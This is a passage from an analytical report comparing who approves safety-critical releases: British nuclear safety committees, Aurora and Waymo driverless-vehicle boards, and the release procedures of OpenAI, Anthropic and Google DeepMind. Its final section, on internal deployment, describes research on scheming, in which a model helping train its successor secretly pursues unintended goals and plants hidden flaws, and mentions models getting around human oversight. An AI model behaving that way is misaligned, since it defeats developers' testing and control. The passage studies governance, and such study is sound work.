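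The operator must refer certain matters to the committee, and ONR expects these to include safety cases and the plant modifications that matter most for safety. The committee can advise the operator to reject a safety submission, but it cannot approve or refuse one itself. ONR insists that the committee remain purely advisory so that the operator stays responsible for the decision.

A chief executive can overrule the committee's experts, but the committee has influence because the operator must explain any rejection of its advice to ONR, a regulator with powers over the site. Within 14 days of a meeting, the operator sends ONR a full record of the discussion and any advice. If it intends to reject any of that advice, even in part, it must notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. ONR also expects the operator to record those reasons in the minutes of the relevant board or management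 meeting and share them with the committee's chair.

This duty covers only formal "advice", which ONR defines as advice that, if ignored, could lead to significant harm to nuclear safety or a breach of the licence. The operator can reject the committee's lesser points without notifying anyone. The duty to notify may therefore depend on whether the minutes describe a concern as advice or as a point to consider. ONR reduces the risk that a serious concern is recorded as a lesser point by expecting the chair to record disagreements and by sending inspectors to observe some meetings.

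| | Aviation safety review board | NASA technical authority | British nuclear safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the expert challenge | Department heads, with the safety manager as adviser | Specialists whose funding is separate from the project | At least seven members, including at least one independent |
| Formal power | Depends on what the company gives it | Must agree to residual safety risks | Can only advise |
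| What happens if the manager in charge disagrees | The accountable executive decides | The dispute goes up, if necessary to the Administrator | The operator can reject the advice but must give reasons |
| Who outside the organisation learns of the disagreement | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically | The regulator |

ONR warns inspectors in its guide that an operator can comply with Licence Condition 13 without having an effective committee. ONR's model also relies on a regulator with the time and expertise to read the minutes and the power to act on them. A company with no such regulator could still appoint independent experts and require its chief executive to give written reasons for rejecting their advice. It could send those reasons to its board of directors, but the directors would then have to judge a technical dispute they might not fully understand.

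## How do self-driving companies decide to remove the human driver?

British nuclear operators must explain themselves to a regulator when they reject their safety committee's advice, but American developers of self-driving vehicles face much less outside scrutiny. According to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (April 2025), the lack of federal rules on autonomy left these companies essentially regulating themselves. Each company decides what "safe enough" means and who in the company judges whether its vehicles meet that standard.

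The decision to remove the driver depends on an argument built from tests, simulations and analysis, and on somebody's judgement that the argument is good enough. Companies cannot settle the question before a launch by counting miles. Aurora (2021) cited an estimate by the research organisation RAND that self-driving vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how often they kill or injure people. A change to the software would restart the count.

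### Aurora's route to a launch

Aurora makes its argument in a safety case. The top-level claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe, and engineers divide this into five claims: the vehicle drives proficiently in normal conditions, fails safely, keeps improving and withstands misuse or attack, and the company is trustworthy. They divide each of these further. Under continuous improvement, for instance, Aurora claims that it monitors safety by measuring safety performance indicators. The evidence might be test results, peer reviews or audits.

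*Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), a paper by Aurora's safety staff, says each claim needs a single owner who makes sure the evidence gets finished. The paper admits that choosing the owner is difficult when software, hardware and product teams all work on the same claim. The same reasoning applies to having a single accountable executive.

*Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) reports that Aurora's safety case covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests by the launch. As part of the evidence, Aurora recreated fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks that occurred on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 cases, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora concluded that the system would have prevented all 29. This is useful evidence about mistakes that human drivers make, but it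 reveals little about mistakes that only a computer would make, because those don't appear in records of human crashes.

When the evidence falls short, Aurora can narrow the conditions in which its trucks operate. It did not design the system for icy roads, so it keeps the trucks off them. At launch it also allowed driverless trips only in sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph.

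Aurora calls the function heads on its Safety Review Board "process owners", and each is responsible for remedying risks from their own function. Before the board decides on a launch, designated process owners review the safety case, test results, main metrics and risk assessments, and check that operating procedures are ready. The board can ask for more work before it signs off.

Aurora's head of software helps decide whether the software's risks are acceptable. This brings the right knowledge to the board, but every member is reviewing some of their own work. Aurora's release process also considers business and legal risks, and the company has not explained how the board weighs them against safety.

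Aurora will not start driverless operations on public roads until it has closed the safety case. Axios reported that the case for the Dallas to Houston route was 99% complete at the end of January 2025, and Aurora launched three months later. How strict this rule is depends on the board, which can accept the risk when a requirement fails its test.

### Who chairs the board, and who signs?

Aurora does not appear to have disclosed who chairs its Safety Review Board. Its 2025 safety report describes the board without naming a chair, and *Testimony of Nat Beuse* (Beuse, 2022) described the board's role to Congress without saying who led it. Aurora describes the sign-off as the board's, so no individual signatory is public either.

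Aurora's undated advertisement for a director of organisational safety gives some idea of how the board works. The director manages the agenda of the company's "highest safety governing body", summarises the risks for members, follows up on decisions and ensures that the accountable executive is properly informed about safety. That last duty would be necessary whether the chief executive, Chris Urmson, chairs the meetings or only hears about them afterwards. The director reports to the chief safety officer, who reported directly to Urmson when Aurora created the post of chief safety officer in April 2023.

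Aurora has adopted aviation's title of accountable executive but hasn't shown whether that person chairs the board, as British guidance recommends. It hasn't published a voting rule or said whether Urmson could veto a launch the board approved or order one it refused. The board may decide collectively, as the safety report describes, or its members may already know what the chief executive wants and go along with it.

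Urmson is also chairman of the company, according to Trucking Dive, so he leads the board of directors, the body that can normally overrule a chief executive.

### The guidance that adapted aviation's model

Aurora's *Self Driving and SMS* (2021) advised other developers to study the FAA's and ICAO's guidance on safety management and adapt it to their own work. It recommended involving senior leaders from the first day and agreeing on terms early, because self-driving companies hire from industries that use different words for the same thing. It said that a hazard-reporting system and executive-led safety committees would be useful early on, and that a broad internal audit programme could come later. This order is practical for a young company, but the committees may work for some time before anyone audits them.

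The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, issued its own report on the subject in 2021, covering vehicles that can drive themselves without relying on a human to take over. The report's full title, as given in Beuse and Lieu's paper, refers to "testing and evaluation", so a company preparing to carry paying customers' freight with nobody at the wheel was using guidance written for an earlier stage. Aurora contributed to the consortium's later best practice on how developers build and support safety cases.

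Developers can also use UL 4600, a voluntary standard for checking that a safety case is thorough. By design, it does not cover road tests in which a human supervises a prototype. Aurora was running such tests, so it had to write the safety-case claims for them itself.

Beuse and Lieu argue that every developer should share its safety case openly, but they oppose making safety cases compulsory. They expect that companies would treat a mandatory safety case as a box to tick, and that enforcement would make the work even less valuable. Beuse also told Congress that Aurora supported keeping self-certification, under which manufacturers themselves declare that their vehicles meet federal standards.

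The concern about box-ticking is reasonable, and Britain's nuclear regulator gives its inspectors a similar warning about safety committees. But the concern is mainly a reason to write and enforce a rule well. A company can also produce a poor safety case voluntarily, and if no regulator reads it, outsiders may not find out until something goes wrong.

### Grounding, audits and outside advice

A company also needs a way to reverse a release. Aurora has a grounding policy for taking its test fleet off the road after an incident, or when one seems imminent, and for returning it to service. Any employee who believes there is an unreasonable risk can report an issue for potential grounding. In its published description, Aurora does not say who orders the trucks to stop or who clears them to return. It also describes the policy as covering "test vehicles", so the policy may not apply to trucks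 in commercial service.

At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, engineers on call day and night can restrict all or part of the fleet, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020). They can therefore act on an urgent problem without first convening a committee of executives.

In 2024, TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety management system against the AVSC's 2021 report. According to Aurora, the auditors praised the company for making safety an independent function and for acting on outside experts' feedback. But Aurora was a leading member of the consortium that wrote the report, and it announced the audit result itself. The findings may well be right, but Aurora would probably not have publicised bad ones.

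In 2026 a second audit examined the safety case itself. Edge Case (2026), a safety engineering firm, spent three months reviewing the structure of the whole case and checking its own choice of claims from it. It concluded that the case was well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 audit because the reviewers checked the support for particular claims. However, Aurora hired them only after the trucks had been running for months.

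Urmson also sits on Edge Case's board of directors. The firm disclosed this and said he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports. Even with that safeguard, its staff were judging the company of one of their own directors. A review by a firm with no such link would have been more convincing.

Aurora's outside Safety Advisory Board has no published power to delay a launch. Jeff Runge, a board member and former head of the US road safety regulator, said in a conversation published by Aurora that the members look at whether the company has met its safety claims. How much this restrains Aurora depends on what its managers do if the board finds that the company has not met them.

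### The observer in the driver's seat

When Aurora launched its service on 1 May 2025, an observer still rode in the back of the cab on some trips. On 16 May Urmson announced that the observer would move to the driver's seat. Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, had requested the change because of prototype parts in the vehicle. Urmson wrote that Aurora was confident the truck did not need a person there to operate safely, but had agreed "after much consideration".

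Urmson also wrote that the observer would not operate the vehicle, while Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed. Both may be true, since someone can be in a position to grab the wheel without having the job of driving. But the safety case depends on whether Aurora relied on the observer to prevent a crash. If it did, it would need evidence about the observer's training and ability to take control in time. Otherwise, the observer added little protection.

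Urmson cited more than 6,000 driverless miles in support of the system, but this is weak evidence about rare failures. A common rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trouble-free miles to get the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence. Even if all 6,000 miles were trouble-free, that rate would be one failure every 2,000 miles (3 ÷ 6,000). These miles would be enough to rule out a truck that fails every few hundred miles, but not to distinguish one that fails every 10,000 miles from one that fails every 10 million.

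Paccar, a supplier, got the operation changed in just over two weeks, even though Aurora's Safety Review Board had given its final sign-off. No public evidence shows that Paccar had a formal veto, but it made the trucks Aurora needed, and Urmson described partnerships as critical to Aurora's long-term strategy. Final authority within a company can therefore give way to a business partner it depends on. Urmson's announcement did not mention the board, so outsiders can't tell whether its members reconsidered the launch or he made the decision himself.

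None of this shows that the original launch was unsafe. Paccar may have known something about its parts that Aurora's tests had missed, or it may have wanted to avoid blame for a crash. Urmson did not identify the parts. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) shows Aurora's first driverless truck without the logo of Peterbilt, Paccar's brand. Paccar may have wanted to avoid being associated with the truck, but there could be other explanations. Paccar was also asking for more caution, which a safety board can easily accept, so the episode doesn't show how Aurora would respond to a partner pressing for an earlier launch.

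### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published more than Aurora about what its decision-makers look at. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo paper, sets out twelve criteria for approving a release. The car industry defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the criteria before it deploys safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces a new vehicle.

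| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well it avoids crashes that other road users set in motion |
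| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often vehicles stop improperly, slow down or get stranded |
| Rules of the road | Whether the system obeys traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury |
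| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", each of which needs review and approval |
| Field safety | New problems found on the road, and whether to suspend service |

Some of the criteria measure driving, and others measure whether staff have done their work properly. For collision avoidance, Waymo compares its system with a benchmark such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. The comparison is demanding because many real drivers are tired or looking at their phones. For risk management, Waymo tracks how many risks remain open and whether staff resolve them on time.

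Waymo's leaders weigh the criteria together, without formally ranking them or combining them into a single score. One failing indicator seldom decides the matter, although individual events have blocked deployments in the past. This flexibility makes sense for a system that can fail in many ways, but it also makes the decision hard to check, because Favarò and colleagues publish no pass marks. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Until that happens, an outsider cannot tell whether Waymo excused a weak result for good reasons or because the release was late.

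### Who decides at Waymo

Each of Waymo's assessment methods has an owner, a specialist who proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A Steering Committee of senior technical and managerial leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision. In 2020, the board had executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, according to Webb and colleagues.

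The Safety Board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, and it can change what the Steering Committee proposes. Setting targets in advance makes it harder to loosen them for a release that is behind schedule. But the same board decides whether a release is good enough, and no single missed target automatically blocks the release.

The specialists present their reports in person on the day of the review, and senior leaders can question them directly. This should reduce the filtering that happens when a warning passes through several managers, although the Steering Committee still writes the recommendation.

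Waymo escalates issues with more residual risk to more senior people, but it has published no process for escalating disagreements. A specialist who thinks the Steering Committee has played down a finding has no stated right of appeal, and Waymo has published no voting rule for its Safety Board. Favarò and colleagues do not name a chair or give the chief executive a specific role. NASA's formal dissent procedure covers such disagreements, and a company could copy it without revealing technical secrets.

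The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce it gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and divide the permitted miles between cities. Suppose Waymo predicts 0.02 serious crashes per million miles (an invented figure). With a cap of 5 million miles it would expect 0.1 serious crashes, and with a cap of 50 million it would expect one. The lower cap limits the damage if the prediction is wrong, although it does not make each mile safer.

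Waymo took a gradual approach when it first removed its drivers. By September 2020, its vehicles had driven more than 20 million miles in self-driving mode, only 74,000 of them without a human driver.

| | Aurora | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Claim owners and process owners | A specialist owner for each method |
| Who approves the release | Safety Review Board | Safety Board, on the Steering Committee's recommendation |
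| Who is accountable | The chief executive | The Safety Board |
| Who chairs the approving board | Not public | Not public |
| What happens if members disagree | No published procedure | No published procedure |

Aurora and Waymo differ most in who is accountable. Aurora names one person, as ICAO recommends, while Waymo makes a committee accountable for the approval process. Waymo's arrangement is a weakness by the reasoning used in aviation, but it does make the people who decide answerable for the decision.

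Aurora must complete its safety case before a driverless launch, while Waymo uses its safety case to test whether its approval process is trustworthy. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the assessment methods, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. These reviewers are independent of the work they examine but are still part of the company.

### What outsiders can check

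Outsiders can see the outline of both companies' reasoning but little of the evidence. In 2021 Aurora published the top four levels of claims in its safety case framework. The test results and judgements that support those claims are at lower levels. Neither company publishes its board's minutes or a list of the risks the board accepted. Developers also file voluntary safety reports with the US road safety regulator, but Axios found that these vary in depth and that some read like marketing brochures.

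Outside audits are becoming more common. Gatik, which develops self-driving trucks for short commercial routes, hired an auditor to validate parts of its safety case. Einride, which also develops autonomous freight vehicles, hired TÜV SÜD to assess its safety governance, including how it structures accountability, according to Sustainable Truck & Van's *TÜV SÜD to certificate Einride's autonomous safety management governance framework*. Such an audit could show who chairs a company's safety board and what happens when its members disagree, if the company agreed to publish those findings.

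Crash records provide a more independent check, but only after a release. Aurora must report certain crashes to federal and state regulators. Over enough miles, these records can show whether the vehicles are safer than human drivers. But a reckless launch may be followed by months without a crash, so the records can't establish whether a board made a careful decision.

Both companies have kept expanding. Aurora announced driverless operations at night in July 2025 and a service from Fort Worth to El Paso that October, followed by its new truck in July 2026. Aurora's release process requires the Safety Review Board to decide on new routes and capabilities like these, so the board has had to judge a series of releases since the first.

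For some of its expansion in California, Waymo needs approval from a public agency as well as from its own Safety Board. In a letter dated 21 November 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an amended area and set of conditions for Waymo's driverless service. Waymo included the letter in a filing with the state's utilities regulator.

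## Who decides on release at AI companies?

Aurora and Waymo approve releases through boards of executives, while the leading developers of advanced AI rely less on committees. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with one other person. Google DeepMind's published procedure does not identify who decides.

These procedures come from frontier safety frameworks, which the companies write themselves and often revise. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so any description of who decides should include the date it applies to.

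The frameworks cover only the gravest risks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's other safety measures cover lesser harms, such as a chatbot giving one patient bad medical advice. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

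### OpenAI's route from test results to a decision

OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

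A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models when it wrote the framework. Its guideline is to halt further development of such a model until it does.

OpenAI staff first run automated tests. These only approximate the dangerous ability, so the company decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside specialists.

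The group considers all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, rather than relying on the score alone. This makes sense because a badly designed test can miss an ability that a determined user would find. Considering other evidence also lets the group decide that a model is below the threshold despite a worrying score.

For a model that needs safeguards, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. Protections might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, or limiting access to trusted customers.

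The Safety Advisory Group then has three options:

1. It can find that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and recommend deployment.
2. It can ask for more evidence that the safeguards work.
3. It can find the safeguards inadequate, and recommend better ones or a different kind of release.

A narrower release resembles Aurora's decision to keep its trucks off icy roads.

OpenAI wants the group's further requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Advisers who could ask for endless tests probably need a limit like this. But the limit also requires them to consider disruption to the company when their main job is to judge the danger.

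Every recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision on whether to release the model, accepts any residual risk, and is responsible for providing the resources the safeguards need.

### Advice that the chief executive can reject

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. The company specifies that its leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot delay a launch by failing to reach a conclusion. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the members, who serve one-year terms, and the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. A recommendation could therefore reflect the judgement of one person who depends on the chief executive for reappointment.

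OpenAI's board of directors, which has a Safety and Security Committee, can reverse the chief executive's decision on a release. OpenAI had already described such a power in December 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023).

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI's tests indicate that a new model has reached High capability in biology. The Safety Advisory Group finds that skilled users can still get around the safeguards, and it recommends limiting the model to vetted research institutions for two months. A competitor is about to launch a similar product, and the chief executive wants a general release next week.

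OpenAI has committed not to deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards. If the group found the safeguards insufficient, the chief executive could deploy the model only by concluding that they are sufficient. The framework does not prevent this, because the chief executive makes the final judgement.

OpenAI documents the group's conclusions and reasoning. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) also requires it to write down why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail. This requirement covers smaller disasters than the older framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

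The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations are meant to inform that justification, but neither framework requires the chief executive to explain why they rejected the group's advice. In the example, the company could write several pages about how strong its safeguards are without mentioning the proposed two-month limit. A British nuclear operator that rejected such advice would have to notify its regulator and give reasons.

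OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. They could then check, for example, whether the company limited a release when the group recommended it. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, although it may redact or summarise it.

The quality of the group's advice depends on the evidence it receives. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The entry links the change to concerns about weaker oversight as OpenAI prepared to go public. It is an AI-generated summary of press coverage in an incident database, so it is weak evidence for the details.

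The reorganisation need not change who decides, but it could affect the decision if the people who now test the models also have to release them on time. OpenAI's framework requires the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report but doesn't require the people who write them to be independent of the team that builds the model.

### Anthropic's two approvers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective from 8 July 2026, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Anthropic committed to creating this post in the first version of the policy, in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The current policy does not name the person who holds the post.

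The two approvers, the chief executive and the officer, base their decision on a Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models and some that only its staff use. Specialists inside the company assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The approvers receive the report with this feedback and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what should happen to any plans that depend on it.

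Those who decide on release at Anthropic have more discretion than they used to. According to GovAI, earlier versions of the company's safety policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version is more conditional. Anthropic now promises to delay in particular circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, it must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

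Anthropic says it made the change because a pause by one careful company could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That is possible, but outsiders could check whether the required safeguards were in place more easily than they can check whether benefits outweigh risks. It therefore matters more than before who makes the judgment and how independent they are.

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and monitors whether the work has enough resources. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means and receives reports of violations.

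At Anthropic, one officer has the power to interpret a rule, apply it and hear complaints about how they applied it. The company limits this problem by letting staff report a breach to at least one other executive. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must also be able to take it to a member of the board of directors. Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review about once a year, which covers whether it followed its main procedures but not whether a release was wise.

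The policy requires both approvals but has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the approvers. It appears to let either one stop a plan by withholding approval. An officer who refused would be in a difficult position if the chief executive could replace them. Refusing would be much easier if only the board could dismiss the officer, but the policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses them.

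Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and may launch several models in between. If a new public model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis. The officer must still approve relevant deployment decisions between reports, but the detailed process of drafting, criticism and joint approval applies to the Risk Report rather than to each launch.

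After approving a report, the chief executive and the officer must promptly share their decisions and the internal feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern Anthropic. The two officials don't have to answer each objection, but directors can ask about the objections more easily than if they saw only the finished report. At least 200 employees must also receive the unredacted report.

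### Google DeepMind's unnamed decider

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets out a detailed procedure for measuring risk. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. This version adds "tracked capability levels" for significant but less severe harm. Staff test how close a new frontier model is to these levels before its first outside release.

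When a Google DeepMind model reaches a capability threshold, the company develops safeguards and assesses the residual risk. If the threshold is a critical capability level, the company must also prepare a safety case, the same kind of structured argument that Aurora uses for its trucks. Google DeepMind releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable.

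Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers governance in a single paragraph, which describes responsibilities as clearly defined and allocated across the organisation. Its wording leaves open whether release decisions fall to one executive, a committee, or different bodies for different products. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a GovAI team member, points out that the framework does not specify who takes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The critique nonetheless describes the new version as a meaningful improvement overall, mainly because of its earlier warning levels and tighter security.

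Google DeepMind may have precise internal rules, and an employee who knew them could tell whether a manager had bypassed the right person. The public can't tell, and after an accident would find it difficult to establish from the framework alone who had accepted the risk.

Many other developers have frameworks too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. Meta published its current one, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework covers catastrophic risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI.

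Meta's previous policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, divided the work into planning, evaluating and mitigating risks, and deciding. A central review process ensured that "senior decision-makers" were involved throughout. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2026, has separate sections on the deployment decision and on oversight. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process for verifying before release that staff have addressed the risks.

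Central review can prevent a product team from approving its own work. But a senior manager described as "involved" might decide, advise or only receive a copy of the papers. Aviation rules require companies to specify who may accept a risk, which avoids this ambiguity.

### How these arrangements compare with aviation's

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal specialists and reviewers, usually with comments from outsiders | Internal and external experts, as needed |
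| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who accepts residual risk | The chief executive or a delegate | The same two people, by approving the Risk Report and the plans that depend on it | The same unnamed function |
| Must the decider record a reason for rejecting advice? | No, but the company must justify accepting the risk | No, but directors receive the internal feedback | The framework has no published rule for disagreements |

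OpenAI comes closest to having an accountable executive, because one person makes the decision, accepts the risk and provides the resources. The main difference is that OpenAI lets its chief executive designate someone else to make all these decisions, but does not state that the chief executive remains answerable for them. ICAO lets an accountable executive delegate responsibility for the work, but not accountability for the result.

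The delegate might also lack the power that the aviation role requires. If a head of research approved releases but had to ask the chief executive for more safety staff, they would not meet the FAA's requirement to control the necessary people.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises but cannot decide, so it works more like a safety manager in aviation than a safety review board. OpenAI's chief executive receives the group's recommendation and the reasons for it but, unlike the chair of a safety review board, does not have to attend the discussion.

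This separation may let people speak more freely because the chief executive is absent. However, the chief executive may miss some of the detail. A recommendation that three members strongly opposed could look much like a unanimous one unless the chair chose to describe the disagreement.

No single person at Anthropic is accountable for a release, so after a bad one each approver could point to the other's approval. But Anthropic's officer has more power than an aviation safety manager, who can only advise, because a release requires the officer's agreement.

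In that respect, the officer is closer to NASA's technical authorities. But NASA's authorities have separate funding and performance appraisals, which help protect them from the managers they judge, and Anthropic's policy does not provide these for the officer.

Google DeepMind's framework includes a safety case and formal acceptance of residual risk, which are both parts of the safety approach used elsewhere. It lacks a named person accountable for the result, the part of that approach that aviation regulators insist on most.

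### When a competitor is less careful

A company under commercial pressure may want to relax its safeguards because a competitor has already released something similar. This argument has some force, since another model with a dangerous ability may add little risk if that ability is already freely available.

OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

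Suppose, using invented figures again, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor launches an equally capable model that stops 90%. OpenAI could drop to 95% and still be the more careful company. It would then let through five times as many dangerous requests as before, so the decision would depend heavily on its judgement that the overall risk had hardly changed. The framework does not send that judgement to anyone more senior than the usual decision-maker.

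Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it may conclude that releasing its own model would add little risk of misuse. The same unnamed governance function reviews that conclusion along with the rest of the evidence.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve a Risk Report alone if a comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it as well. When Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this comparison, it must also describe its competitors' safeguards and its own efforts to encourage regulation.

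This seems the best of the three approaches, because the managers closest to the competition do not make the final decision on whether it excuses a risk. Its effect depends on Anthropic admitting that the comparison with competitors affected its conclusion, since a report that mentioned competitors but based its conclusion on other grounds would not need the extra approval.

### Models that stay inside the company

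Most release rules apply when a product reaches customers. That works fairly well for aircraft, which pose little danger to the public while they are still in the factory. But an AI model can do consequential work as soon as its developer's own staff have access to it, such as writing the company's software, running experiments, or helping train the next model.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The report, written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describes internal use as a blind spot in governance. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep their best models internal for a time. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do some of their work may give its owner a lead that grows as the model helps to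 build better ones.

The report emphasises two dangers. The first is that a model helping to build its successor might secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend, a behaviour researchers call scheming. If it introduced a hidden flaw into the new model's training, the company might run all its pre-release tests on an already compromised model. The second is that a small group could use very capable systems to gain power without the public or the government noticing.

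A rule that begins "before external deployment" would not address either danger in time. The three companies have extended their frameworks to some internal uses, but each framework leaves gaps.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers AI agents used only by OpenAI's staff if they represent a substantial increase in capability. Before large-scale internal use, a model that reaches High capability in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misbehaving on its own. For a model that reaches High capability in speeding up AI research, the specific guideline is tighter security, which helps against theft but does less about a model that misuses access its developers have given it. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

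Anthropic's Risk Reports include an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks of serious misbehaviour or automated research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this covers any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

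The delay can be longer than 30 days because the period starts when the company makes its determination. If staff began using a model on 1 March and Anthropic made its determination on 20 March, the analysis would be due by 19 April, seven weeks after staff began using the model. Anthropic must discuss in its next Risk Report whether such decisions still appear reasonable, which is useful for learning but comes too late to prevent harm.

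Google DeepMind distinguishes most clearly between internal and external deployment. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to control its own staff. For models that could undermine human control or greatly accelerate AI research, the governance function must also approve "high-risk" internal deployments in advance. Prior approval is a stronger check than a report afterwards, but the requirement does not cover further development or internal uses that the company does not class as high-risk.

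### A team and a board for internal use

Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies inside each company, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Together they would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's rules through technical monitoring and human review. The company would test a model for scheming before its own staff could use it. It would also decide who may use the model and for what, and limit more sensitive access to people who need it.

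Before internal use began, the company would prepare a document on the model's abilities, test results and safeguards, and share it with selected staff and government agencies. It would also plan with governments for emergencies in which the bodies and other protections failed. The reasoning is that each layer will miss some dangers, which the next may stop.

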